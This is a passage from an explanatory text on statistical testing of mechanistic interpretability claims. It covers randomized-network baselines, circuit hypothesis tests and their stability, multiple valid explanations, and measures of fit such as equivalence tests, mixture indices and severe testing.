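1. Apply the method to the trained network and compute a statistic $T_{\text{obs}}$, such as the probe's accuracy.
2. Randomize the network, apply the method again from scratch, and compute the same statistic.
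3. Repeat step 2 for $B$ randomized networks, which gives $T^{(1)},\dots,T^{(B)}$.

The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

They tried this on three kinds of probe, with 20 randomized networks each. For sentiment, now with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the randomized networks. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomized networks, and by a smaller margin than they beat guessing, the usual baseline. The third probe predicted the coordinates of places from their names. For this probe, the researchers kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the start of the network, and randomized the later layers. The embeddings already contained some information about location,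 but the last trained layers still did better than the randomized ones.

BERT may still represent sentiment even though the sentiment result wasn't significant. With 20 randomized networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the trained network has to outperform all 20 to reach the 5 per cent level. If one of them does as well, the p-value is 0.095. The trained network's advantage also grew in the later layers, and testing more randomized networks might have made it significant.

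### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Descriptions of sparse autoencoder features can also score well on random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of each model. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

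Heap and colleagues had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, then scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, and the control scored near chance. The random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low. Earlier work on one-layer transformers also found a clear gap between trained and random networks.

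The descriptions of the random networks' features could still be accurate, because many of these features were active on a single word, such as "small" or "tasks", and a description that names the word predicts such a feature well. Features became active on a wider variety of tokens in later layers of the trained networks, but not of the random ones. Only the trained networks had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, a difference that the average score didn't show.

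Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve, or even amplify, structure already in the text, where most words are rare. If so, the autoencoders are correctly describing a simple computation that requires no training. The comparison therefore makes a high average score weaker evidence of learned computation, but a description can still be accurate about when its feature is active. They tested only Pythia models and don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

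### Matching any algorithm to any network

Intervening on a network doesn't necessarily solve the problem. To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers have to match the algorithm's variables to the network's activations. In the earlier example with the variables $p$ and $q$, they used a linear conversion. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call it an alignment map, and prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task. The match is perfect, in that every swap of activations between inputs has the effect that the algorithm predicts. The proof makes five assumptions:

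- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers.

Roughly, the result holds because the activations identify the input. A complicated enough map can recover the input from them, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and supply activations that make the network produce that output. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

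Sutter and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as maps, to test whether such maps could be found in practice, which the theorem doesn't establish. They tested Pythia models on the indirect-object task, using an algorithm that checks the order of the names. The maps reached 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task at all and so fall outside the theorem. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map scored almost perfectly at every stage of the model's training.

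Linear maps seem safer because they followed the model's own performance more closely, though even they sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task. Restricting the map to linear functions also assumes that networks encode information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't formally justify preferring the linear results.

Held-out data helps here if it differs enough from the training data. The non-linear map scored poorly when the test sentences contained names that hadn't appeared in its training data. Researchers can also fit the same kind of map to a random network and report both scores.

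### Random circuits

A circuit should also be compared with other circuits, because many parts of a network may perform a task reasonably well. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* presents five tests for this. Each treats a circuit as a set of edges, the connections between attention heads and other parts of the network. The score $s$ measures how well the network or circuit does on an input. The faithfulness error is the squared difference between the network's score and the circuit's score, averaged over inputs.

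| Test | Null hypothesis | Reference distribution | Result needed to pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalence | The circuit outperforms the network on between 40 and 60 per cent of inputs | Number of wins at the edge of this range | Null not rejected |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the remaining network's scores are independent of the full network's | The same scores, paired at random | Null not rejected |
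| Minimality | Removing a given edge matters more than removing an irrelevant edge over 90 per cent of the time | Edges on random paths added to the circuit | Null not rejected for any edge |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90 per cent of the time | Random circuits of a chosen size | Null rejected |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90 per cent of the time | Random circuits from the rest of the network, or from all of it | Null rejected |

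The minimality test needs a set of irrelevant edges, but nobody knows which edges in the circuit are irrelevant. The researchers therefore add a random path to the circuit and assume that it contributes nothing. They measure the effect of removing edge $e$ from circuit $C$ as

$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,s(C(x),y) - s(C_{-e}(x),y)\,\big|,$$

where $C_{-e}$ is the circuit without the edge. They compare this with the effect of removing an added edge from the enlarged circuit, using 1,000 or 10,000 such edges depending on the task. For independence, they use a kernel-based measure of dependence and recompute it after shuffling one set of scores. For sufficiency and partial necessity, they build 100 random circuits by joining random paths from input to output.

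They tested six circuits. Two came from small transformers that a program called Tracr had built to carry out known algorithms, so the correct circuits were known. The other four came from trained transformers:

- The induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.
- The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.
- The indirect-object circuit picks the right name in sentences like the one about Anna and Tom.
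- The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

| Test | Tracr (both) | Induction | Docstring | Indirect object | Greater-than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Unclear | Fail | Fail |
| Sufficiency, with random circuits of this share of the network | – | Pass at 30% | Pass at 30% | Pass at 90% | Pass at 90% |
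| Partial necessity, compared with the rest of the network | – | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Partial necessity, compared with the whole network | – | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

All four circuits from trained transformers failed the equivalence test by a wide margin. The indirect-object circuit outperformed the network on 24 per cent of inputs, and the other three did so on 3 to 10 per cent. But the test counts only which did better, not by how much, so a circuit that was slightly worse on every input would fail just as badly. The Tracr circuits score exactly the same as their networks, so they satisfy the requirement by design.

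The paper contradicts itself on whether the docstring circuit is minimal. The main text says the circuit passes the minimality test, but an appendix says that only the induction and Tracr circuits pass, and that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges stand out from irrelevant ones.

The researchers also used the minimality test to shrink circuits, removing edges one after another, starting with those that mattered least. The greater-than circuit stayed as faithful as before after losing about half of its edges, and the indirect-object circuit did so after losing about a fifth. Many of the edges in these published circuits were therefore not needed to reproduce the network's behaviour on the task. As the researchers removed more edges from the indirect-object circuit, its faithfulness sometimes rose and sometimes fell, partly because some of its heads push the output away from the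 right answer.

The sufficiency results are more favourable. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90 per cent of the network. With 100 random circuits, significance at the 5 per cent level means that the tested circuit is more faithful than at least 96 of them.

The partial necessity results are harder to interpret. For the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire network. This happened when the researchers replaced activations with their values on altered prompts, but not when they set the activations to zero. They conclude that a circuit's quality can't be judged only by the damage from removing it.

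Other researchers have compared circuits with random sets of the same size. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits beat all 100 random sets of edges it was compared with. Even so, at the 95 per cent confidence level, up to about 3 per cent of random sets could be better than a given circuit. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a network that classifies particle jets from physics experiments, and identifies a circuit of six of its 16 attention heads. The circuit scored 0.953, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with an average of 0.869 for random groups of six heads. Eight of the 200 random groups scored at least as high as the circuit. There are 8,008 possible groups, so roughly 320 of them probably match or beat the circuit, and its score alone gives no reason to prefer it to those.

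### When passing means failing to reject

A circuit passes the equivalence, independence and minimality tests when researchers fail to reject the null hypothesis. This can happen because the circuit is good or because the test is weak. The indirect-object circuit outperformed the network on only 24 per cent of inputs. A circuit with that rate would pass the equivalence test about 4 per cent of the time with 100 inputs, but about 73 per cent of the time with ten. A researcher could therefore make such a circuit more likely to pass by collecting less data.

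The induction circuit may have passed the independence test partly because it was tested on only 40 sequences, and dependence is harder to detect in a small sample. Its measured dependence was 0.001, the same to three decimal places as for the docstring and indirect-object circuits, which failed, although these figures may not be comparable between tasks.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* acknowledges that it did not measure how often bad circuits pass the equivalence and independence tests. The Tracr results show only that correct circuits can pass. Researchers could measure how often bad circuits pass by removing important edges from a known circuit and counting how often the damaged version passes.

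The tests for sufficiency and partial necessity work the other way round, because their null hypothesis is that the circuit isn't special. Too little data then makes a good circuit fail, which is a safer mistake for someone deciding whether to trust it. The two directions are easy to confuse. The caption of the paper's results table says a tick means a rejected null hypothesis, but for equivalence, independence or minimality a tick must mean that the circuit passed. Researchers who want to show that a circuit is close to the network can reverse the null hypothesis and require evidence that the difference is small.

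### Correcting for many tests

The salmon problem arises whenever researchers run many tests and report the ones that succeed. The 300 film-review sentences have at most 299 independent directions of variation. Even if none were related to sentiment, testing each at the 5 per cent level would produce about 15 significant correlations.

The Bonferroni correction solves this by lowering the significance threshold, but a lower threshold requires more randomized networks. BERT has 12 layers, so testing them all at an overall level of 5 per cent requires a p-value of about 0.004 for each layer. The smallest possible p-value with 20 randomized networks is 0.048, so no layer could pass, however good its probe. The researchers would need at least 239 networks.

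The correction can also make a test too lenient. In the minimality test, rejecting the null hypothesis means finding an unnecessary edge. If a circuit has 100 edges, the threshold for each falls from 0.05 to 0.0005, so the test misses more unnecessary edges and the circuit is more likely to pass. The correction guards against wrongly labeling edges unnecessary, but a reader who suspects that the circuit is too big is more concerned about the unnecessary edges that the test misses.

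Researchers also make many comparisons when they search for an explanation, even if they run only one test at the end. The test with randomized networks accounts for this because it repeats the search on each network, but a comparison with random circuits does not. If someone generated 1,000 random circuits and kept the most faithful, it would almost certainly beat at least 96 of 100 new random circuits and pass the sufficiency test. It would be unusually faithful, but the person who found it would have learned nothing about how the network works.

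### Circuits that change with the data

A researcher who repeats the search for a circuit on slightly different data may find a different one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much the circuits differ. They studied three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using methods that score each edge by its effect on the output and keep the most important edges.

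The first source of variation is the network itself. When the researchers computed the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on each input, the effects typically had a standard deviation of about half their mean. Exact calculation is slow, so most researchers use a gradient-based approximation. With one common approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

To see how this affected the circuits, they drew 100 new datasets from the original inputs, sampling with replacement, and searched for a circuit in each. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The average was 0.56, or about 72 shared edges for two circuits of 100 edges each. That is far more than chance, since two random sets of 100 edges from a network of 10,000 would share about one. But over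 a quarter of the edges in each circuit would be missing from the other. Circuits from newly generated datasets or paraphrased prompts overlapped more, with averages of about 0.8.

The choice of method sometimes mattered even more. For the indirect-object task in one Llama model, the circuit from one method had an overlap of only 0.07 with a typical circuit from the seven methods compared. However, these circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on 69 to 82 per cent of inputs, so they provide little evidence about how stable a good circuit would be.

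Even choices that seem irrelevant can change which circuit is found. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that circuits varied substantially when only the order in which a search algorithm considers the heads in each layer was changed. With another algorithm, changing the names in the indirect-object prompts also changed the circuit. Discovered circuits are still more stable than random ones. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied several defensible choices of analysis and found that circuits of a fixed size had an instability of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size.

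Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the overlap between circuits from at least 100 resampled datasets. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8. More data or better approximations might reduce the instability. But if several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, researchers cannot determine which is right by collecting more data of the same kind.

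### Several explanations that all pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network, and 85 gave the right answer on every input.

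They then tried to explain each neuron in these circuits as a logical operation, such as AND or OR. An explanation counted as valid if the neurons' activations always agreed with the operations assigned to them. The circuits had an average of 536 valid explanations each, or 45,543 in total.

Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit didn't solve the problem. There are several ways to compute XOR, and the researchers tested two:

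$$(A \text{ or } B) \text{ and not } (A \text{ and } B)$$

$$(A \text{ and not } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and not } A)$$

Both algorithms reached 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy in the same network. Across the two algorithms, 159 different assignments of variables to neurons achieved this accuracy. The first algorithm computes whether at least one input is 1 and the second does not, so they describe different intermediate steps in the network's computation.

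Larger networks had more valid explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from eight to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number but still left more than one. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

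Some of these explanations differ only slightly, for example by one unnecessary connection, and preferring simpler explanations would remove many of them. But Méloux and colleagues found that this preference still didn't single out one explanation. They accept that large language models may behave differently from such small networks, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

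When an explanation passes, researchers can conclude that its predictions hold for the kinds of inputs and interventions they tested. If they want to predict or control the network within that range, it may not matter which of the successful explanations they use. But they can't conclude that the network works as the explanation describes, because an incompatible explanation might have passed too. A claim, such as that a particular neuron is necessary, is safer if all the successful explanations they can find agree on it.

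When the explanations disagree, researchers can look for an input or intervention on which they make different predictions, such as the sentence about a woman who is a doctor. Sometimes no such test may exist. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

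## Deciding which discrepancies refute an explanation

Incompatible explanations can all pass the same test, but almost any simplified explanation will fail if researchers collect enough data. Suppose an explanation predicts that the year unit is active on 1 per cent of the tokens that aren't years, and the actual rate is 1.05 per cent. On 10,000 such tokens, the unit would be active about 105 times instead of 100, an excess of half a standard deviation. On a million tokens, it would be active about 10,500 times instead of 10,000, an excess of five standard deviations, and on 100 million the excess would be 50 standard deviations. Only the number of tokens changes between these tests, and hardly anyone who uses the unit would notice the difference between 1 and 1.05 per cent.

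Berkson (1938), in *Some Difficulties of Interpretation Encountered in the Application of the Chi-Square Test*, raised this problem about the chi-square test, which compares the counts in a dataset with the counts a model predicts. He claimed that the test would reject a normal curve fitted to 200,000 or so measurements of any real quantity. Since we know the result of the large test in advance, he argued, it "is no test at all", and there seems to be no use in running the test on a smaller sample. Lindsay and Liu (2009) quote the passage in *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World*.

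A simplified explanation is never exactly correct, so a test with enough data can reject it. Anyone with a language model can collect 200,000 activations, which is more than the number of people in most surveys. A better-calibrated p-value doesn't help, because calibration concerns how often a test rejects a correct explanation. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) say much the same about social science, where a fairly moderate amount of data is often enough to reject any model now in use, but they still think fitting such models is worthwhile.

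Statisticians therefore distinguish statistical significance, which means that chance alone is unlikely to have produced a difference, from practical significance, which means that the difference is big enough to matter. Lindsay and Liu turn the effect of sample size into a measure of fit. Their credibility index $N^*$ is the sample size at which a test would reject the model half the time. For a predicted rate $p_0$ and a true rate $p$, a test at the 5 per cent level gives roughly

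$$N^* \approx \frac{1.96^2\,p_0(1-p_0)}{(p-p_0)^2}.$$

At a true rate of 1.05 per cent, it would take about 152,000 tokens to have an even chance of rejecting the year explanation. At the 2.4 per cent observed in the earlier test, a few hundred would be enough. In an example from Lindsay and Liu, the blood pressures of 1,239 women clearly failed a test for normality. The index was 315, and samples of 100 would fail just 13 per cent of the time. The index depends on the choice of test, and estimating it well takes a dataset many times larger than the index.

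### What a wrong model estimates

Rejecting an explanation doesn't make its estimates worthless. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, studied what happens when analysts choose the parameters that make the data most probable, but no parameters give the true distribution. As the data accumulate, the estimates still settle on a definite value. Write $g$ for the true distribution and $f(x;\theta)$ for the model. The estimates approach the parameters with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth:

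$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{X\sim g}\left[\log\frac{g(X)}{f(X;\theta)}\right]$$

This value can be hard to interpret. In the earlier test, the unit was active on 240 of 9,800 tokens that weren't years. Suppose 150 of those tokens were other four-digit numbers, such as prices and street addresses, and the unit was active on 140 of them and on only 100 of the other 9,650, about 1 per cent. If an explanation used a single rate for all tokens that aren't years, the estimate would be 2.4 per cent, which is too low for the four-digit numbers and too high for the rest. On articles with half as many four-digit numbers, the estimate would fall to about 1.7 per cent, even though the unit hadn't changed.

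Misspecification also affects the uncertainty of an estimate. White showed that the standard tests are invalid for a misspecified model and provided replacements. For one parameter, the corrected variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{B}{nA^2}, \qquad A = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial^2 \log f}{\partial\theta^2}\right], \qquad B = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log f}{\partial\theta}\right)^2\right],$$

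where the derivatives are taken at $\theta^*$. If the model is right, $A$ equals $B$ and the formula reduces to the usual one, so a difference between them is a sign of misspecification. Suppose the explanation says that activations on years have a standard deviation of 1, but it is really 2. Then $A$ is 1 and $B$ is 4. The estimated mean activation is still accurate on average, but its standard error is twice what the explanation implies.

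The closest model in this sense may not be close in the way a researcher needs. Gelman and Shalizi note that the effect of misspecification on the quantities of scientific interest can range from negligible to profound. Researchers therefore also need to measure how far the best version of an explanation is from the truth.

### Setting cases aside

Rudas, Clogg and Lindsay (1994), in *A New Index of Fit Based on Mixture Methods for the Analysis of Contingency Tables*, measure the smallest share of cases that one would have to set aside for a model to fit the rest perfectly. If $P$ is the distribution of the data and $\mathcal{H}$ is the model, the index is

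$$\pi^* = \inf\{\pi : P = (1-\pi)M + \pi R,\; M \in \mathcal{H}\},$$

where $R$ can be any distribution at all. When the explanation fixes all of its probabilities, $\mathcal{H}$ contains only one distribution $M$, and the formula becomes

$$\pi^* = 1 - \min_x \frac{P(x)}{M(x)}.$$

In the test of the year unit, the explanation predicted that the unit would be active on 95 per cent of years, but it was active on 170 of 200, or 85 per cent. The index for years is therefore $1 - 0.85/0.95$, or about 10.5 per cent. Because 170 is 95 per cent of about 179, the researchers would have to set aside 21 of the years on which the unit was silent to match the prediction. For the other tokens, they would have to set aside 143 of the 240 active ones, or about 1.5 per cent of the 9,800. In the example with a million tokens, setting aside about 505 tokens, or 0.05 per cent, would remove the five-standard-deviation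 excess.

The index can rank how well a model fits two datasets in the opposite order from a significance test. Rudas and colleagues analysed the hair and eye colour of 592 people, and the income and number of children of 25,263 households. In both cases, the model treated the two variables as unrelated. The chi-square statistic was 138 for the colours and 569 for the households, so the model seems to fit the households much worse. But the index was 30 per cent for the colours and 10 per cent for the households. They say that whether 10 per cent is small enough depends on the purpose of the analysis.

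Small samples make the index too high. In *Bias-corrected estimation of the Rudas-Clogg-Lindsay mixture index of fit*, Reiczigel, Ispány and colleagues (2018) simulated 70-cell tables from a model that was exactly right. The index should have been zero, but it averaged 29 per cent with 700 cases and 11 per cent with 7,000. They also found that the original 95 per cent confidence limits sometimes held only 53 per cent of the time, and developed a correction based on resampling the data.

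Continuous activations cause another problem, which more data can't solve. Suppose the explanation predicts normally distributed activations with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, but the real mean is 4.1. Far below 4, real activations are much rarer than the explanation predicts, and setting cases aside can't make up the shortfall. The ratio $P(x)/M(x)$ falls towards zero there, so the index is 100 per cent even though the error is trivial. If the researchers record only whether each activation is above or below 4, the index is 8 per cent.

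The index also treats all cases as equally important. It is 10.5 per cent for years and only 1.5 per cent for other tokens, but other tokens are 49 times as common. Of the 410 tokens on which the unit was active, 240, or 59 per cent, were not years, whereas the explanation predicted 34 per cent. The discrepancy on other tokens is therefore the bigger problem for someone using the unit to search for years, despite its smaller index. Someone who wants to remove every date from a set of documents would worry more about the missed years.

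### Stating a margin in advance

Researchers can avoid Berkson's problem by testing a different hypothesis. In an equivalence test, they first state the smallest difference that would matter, called the margin $\Delta$. The null hypothesis is that the difference is at least this large, so they can call the explanation close enough only if the data rule that out. For a rate, this means checking whether the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies within the margin:

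$$p_0 - \Delta \;<\; \hat p \pm 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} \;<\; p_0 + \Delta$$

The margin should come from the intended use. Suppose someone using the unit to search for years can tolerate up to 40 per cent of hits being false. If 2 per cent of tokens are years and the unit is active on 95 per cent of them, its activation rate on other tokens can rise from 1 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, so the margin is 0.3 percentage points.

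| Tokens that aren't years | Active tokens | 90% interval for the rate | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.48% to 1.52% | Undecided |
| 1,000,000 | 10,500 | 1.03% to 1.07% | Close enough |
| 9,800 | 240 | 2.19% to 2.71% | Too far from 1% |

An ordinary significance test would pass the explanation in the first row and reject it in the second. The equivalence test gives more sensible results, because 1,000 tokens are too few to show that the rate is close to 1 per cent. To show that an explanation is wrong enough to matter, researchers can reverse the test and try to rule out all differences smaller than the margin. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* calls this a minimum effect test, and the explanation in the last row fails it.

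Ke-Hai Yuan, who applies equivalence tests to whole statistical models, calls ordinary significance tests clumsy when researchers want to keep using a model. But the value of an equivalence test depends on its margin, the largest discrepancy it tolerates. Lindsay and Liu trace the idea of a tolerance zone around a model to Hodges and Lehmann in 1954, who said little about how wide the zone should be. Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the data can make almost any explanation pass. A margin can also be right for one source of text and wrong for another. For example, if only 0.2 per cent of tokens are years, 84 per cent of the hits will be false even when the unit behaves exactly as predicted.

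### Tolerating small departures

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, build a tolerance into Bayes' theorem. Ordinary updating assumes that the model produced exactly the recorded data. Miller and Dunson assume only that it produced data close to them. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and treat the permitted distance as uncertain, with a mean of $1/\alpha$. The updated distribution is then approximately

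$$\pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i\mid\theta)^{\zeta_n}, \qquad \zeta_n = \frac{1}{1+n/\alpha},$$

up to a constant. The power $\zeta_n$ reduces the weight of each observation, so $n$ observations count as only $n\zeta_n$. This number never exceeds $\alpha$, however much data there is.

In the simplest example, experimenters test whether an outcome occurs exactly half the time. It does, but small recording errors raise the observed rate to 51 per cent. Starting from even odds, ordinary updating on 100,000 trials gives the correct hypothesis a probability of about one in two million. If the experimenters allow for errors of around two percentage points, $\alpha$ is 1,250 and the hypothesis keeps a probability of about 96 per cent. With the same tolerance, an observed rate of 56 per cent would reduce that probability to about 0.4 per cent, so the data can still refute a hypothesis that is badly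 wrong.

For the year unit, a tolerance of 0.3 percentage points corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 2,200. A million tokens would then count as about 2,200, and the difference between 1 and 1.05 per cent would amount to one active token. The 9,800 tokens in the earlier test would count as about 1,800. The unit would be active on 44 of these instead of the predicted 18, still six standard deviations too many.

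This approach also prevents large samples from favouring needlessly complicated models. Miller and Dunson generated data from two groups with skewed distributions and fitted a model that assumes every group is normal. As the sample grew, the ordinary method split the two groups into more and more small ones, because several normal curves fit a skewed shape better than one does. The method with a tolerance settled on two groups. Interpretability researchers could have the same problem when they compare explanations on millions of tokens, because a rule with hundreds of exceptions may eventually score higher than a simple rule that is almost right.

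Miller and Dunson acknowledge that their method can leave more uncertainty than necessary if the model is better than expected. In *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026), Li, Nguyen, Lai and colleagues add that choosing the tolerance can require dozens of runs of a slow fitting procedure. They also say that the method has no formal guarantee of correctness and can fail in simple cases. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) develops a related method that gives the data points unequal weights.

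### Severe tests

A tolerance limits the size of an error, but even a small error can matter if it follows a pattern. Gelman and Shalizi point out that statistical models typically treat their errors as patternless noise, an assumption that researchers can test. In one of their projects, their first model of how income affects voting in the United States assumed that the effect was the same in every state. When they plotted the data, they saw that the gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They changed the model partly because the errors were large and partly because the pattern showed what it had left out.

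Gelman and Shalizi check a model to learn how it fails, since they already know it is false. They borrow the idea of a severe test from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test of a claim is severe if it would probably expose an error in the claim if there were one. *Many Perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"*, a 2019 collection of commentaries, notes that Gelman regards this version of Bayesian statistics as close to Mayo's approach, even though Mayo leans against Bayesian methods.

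Severity can be expressed as a probability. Suppose the unit is active on $k$ tokens that aren't years, and researchers conclude that its rate on such tokens is at most $p_1$. The severity of the test is the probability that they would have seen more than $k$ active tokens if the rate were really $p_1$:

$$\mathrm{SEV}(p \le p_1) = P(K > k;\; p = p_1)$$

If the unit is active on 10 of 1,000 tokens, the claim that its rate is at most 1.3 per cent has a severity of about 0.75. If it is active on 10,500 of a million tokens, the severity is almost 1. The same million tokens are strong evidence that the rate isn't exactly 1 per cent, and even stronger evidence that it isn't above 1.3 per cent.

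More data doesn't make a test severe if the test measures the wrong thing. The unit was active on only 10 of the 20 years before 1900 but on all 180 later years, and its overall rate was exactly as predicted. That match supported a claim about the average rate, but not the claim that the unit responds to early years.

### Where to put the blame

Even a severe test doesn't show what went wrong when an explanation fails. Suppose researchers replace the activations outside a circuit and the circuit gives the wrong answers. Their prediction relied on the explanation $E$, but also on auxiliary assumptions $A_1,\dots,A_k$, for example that the replacement activations were suitable and that the inputs were typical. In logical terms,

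$$(E \wedge A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_k) \Rightarrow \text{prediction}.$$

If the prediction is false, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the result doesn't show which. This is the Duhem–Quine problem, and it means that a defender of the explanation can always blame an auxiliary assumption.

Sometimes the auxiliary assumption is at fault. Hu and colleagues report that activation patching results can vary with how researchers corrupt the prompt and which measure they use. When researchers disable attention heads, later parts of the network can partly compensate, by an amount that depends on the input. A small effect could therefore mean that a head is unimportant or that later parts compensated for its removal. Hu and colleagues compare this to experiments on zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' singing immediately, but after permanent damage to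 the region, their singing recovers.

An explanation can also fail a test because of how researchers recorded the data. Lindsay and Liu tested whether the heights of 2,603 women followed a normal distribution. The heights passed when recorded to a tenth of a centimetre but failed decisively when rounded to whole centimetres. An interpretability researcher who changes the threshold for counting a neuron as active could likewise change the test result without learning anything new about the neuron.

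Gelman and Shalizi note that researchers can often find separate evidence about the auxiliary assumptions. For example, they can try their replacement method on a network whose circuit they already know. They can also repeat the test with zeros, means and activations from other inputs. If the explanation fails every time, the choice of replacement values is less likely to be the reason, though all three methods might still make other parts of the network compensate in the same way.

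### Questions to ask about a discrepancy

Researchers can use these ideas to work out what a discrepancy means for an explanation.

1. Is it inside the stated scope? The year explanation covers news articles, so it isn't wrong if the unit responds to numbers in computer code. The researchers must have set this limit before the test.
2. Does it survive a change of auxiliary assumptions? If a circuit fails with one kind of replacement activation and passes with another, the researchers don't yet know whether the circuit is wrong.
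3. Does it contradict a claim, or only the noise term? If activations on years vary twice as much as predicted, the unit may still detect years. If it is silent on years before 1900, that contradicts the claim that it responds equally to all years.
4. Is it systematic? If the 140 excess activations were scattered among unrelated words, a higher error rate would describe them well enough. Since they are on prices and addresses, the explanation is missing something specific.
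5. Is it large for the intended use? An excess of 0.05 percentage points makes no difference to someone searching for years. An excess of 1.4 points makes most of the results false.
6. Does a rival avoid it? If the unit detects all four-digit numbers with probability 0.95, it should be active on about 142 of the 150 prices and addresses, and it was active on 140. But this rival has the same trouble as the original explanation with the 30 missed years.

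The third question needs care, because a pattern in the noise can mean that the explanation is missing a claim. Suppose the unit responds to every year in some articles but fails to respond to any year in others. The researchers could keep their claim and drop the assumption that responses are independent, but they should also check what the articles where the unit fails have in common. If those articles are all about sport, the explanation has left out the topic of the article.

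People disagree about whether a discrepancy can refute an explanation when no rival avoids it. Gelman and Shalizi summarise Thomas Kuhn as saying that scientists usually tolerate anomalies until these cause a crisis and a new theory can form. They argue that one can reject a model without having a replacement. Physicists at the start of the twentieth century could see from the orbit of Mercury and other anomalies that Newtonian physics had serious problems, before they had relativity or quantum mechanics. A discrepancy that is within an explanation's scope, survives changes of method and contradicts a claim shows that the claim is false, whether or not anyone has a better one. Whether to keep using the explanation until a better one is found is a separate decision, which depends partly on the size of the discrepancy and the available rivals.

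### A case with two discrepancies

Chan and colleagues' explanation of the bracket-checking network had two discrepancies that should be judged differently. In the first version, they claimed that the count heads only compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets, but these heads also rejected strings such as ")(()", which has equal numbers of both.

The discrepancy contradicts a claim about what the count heads do. It is systematic because it concerns strings that start with a closing bracket, which the explanation is supposed to cover. Researchers can check for it by recording the heads' outputs while the network runs normally, without choosing replacement activations. A rival explanation, in which the count heads also check the first bracket, avoids the problem and did better under causal scrubbing.

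How much the discrepancy matters depends on how the explanation is used. It hardly matters for predicting the network's answers, because a string that starts with a closing bracket is always unbalanced, and the depth head should detect this anyway. But it leads to a wrong prediction about what the network would do without the depth head. The first version implies that the network would then accept ")(()", while the count heads would still flag it as unbalanced. The discrepancy therefore refutes the claim about the count heads, although the explanation can still be used to predict the network's answers.

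The improved version still had a loss of 0.30, compared with 0.0003 for the network itself. That gap is also inside the explanation's scope and far too large to be chance, so it is a good reason to keep investigating. But it doesn't refute any particular claim, because it is an average over many strings. Some of it may come from the test itself, since drawing many activations separately can magnify small errors.

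### Faithfulness and usefulness

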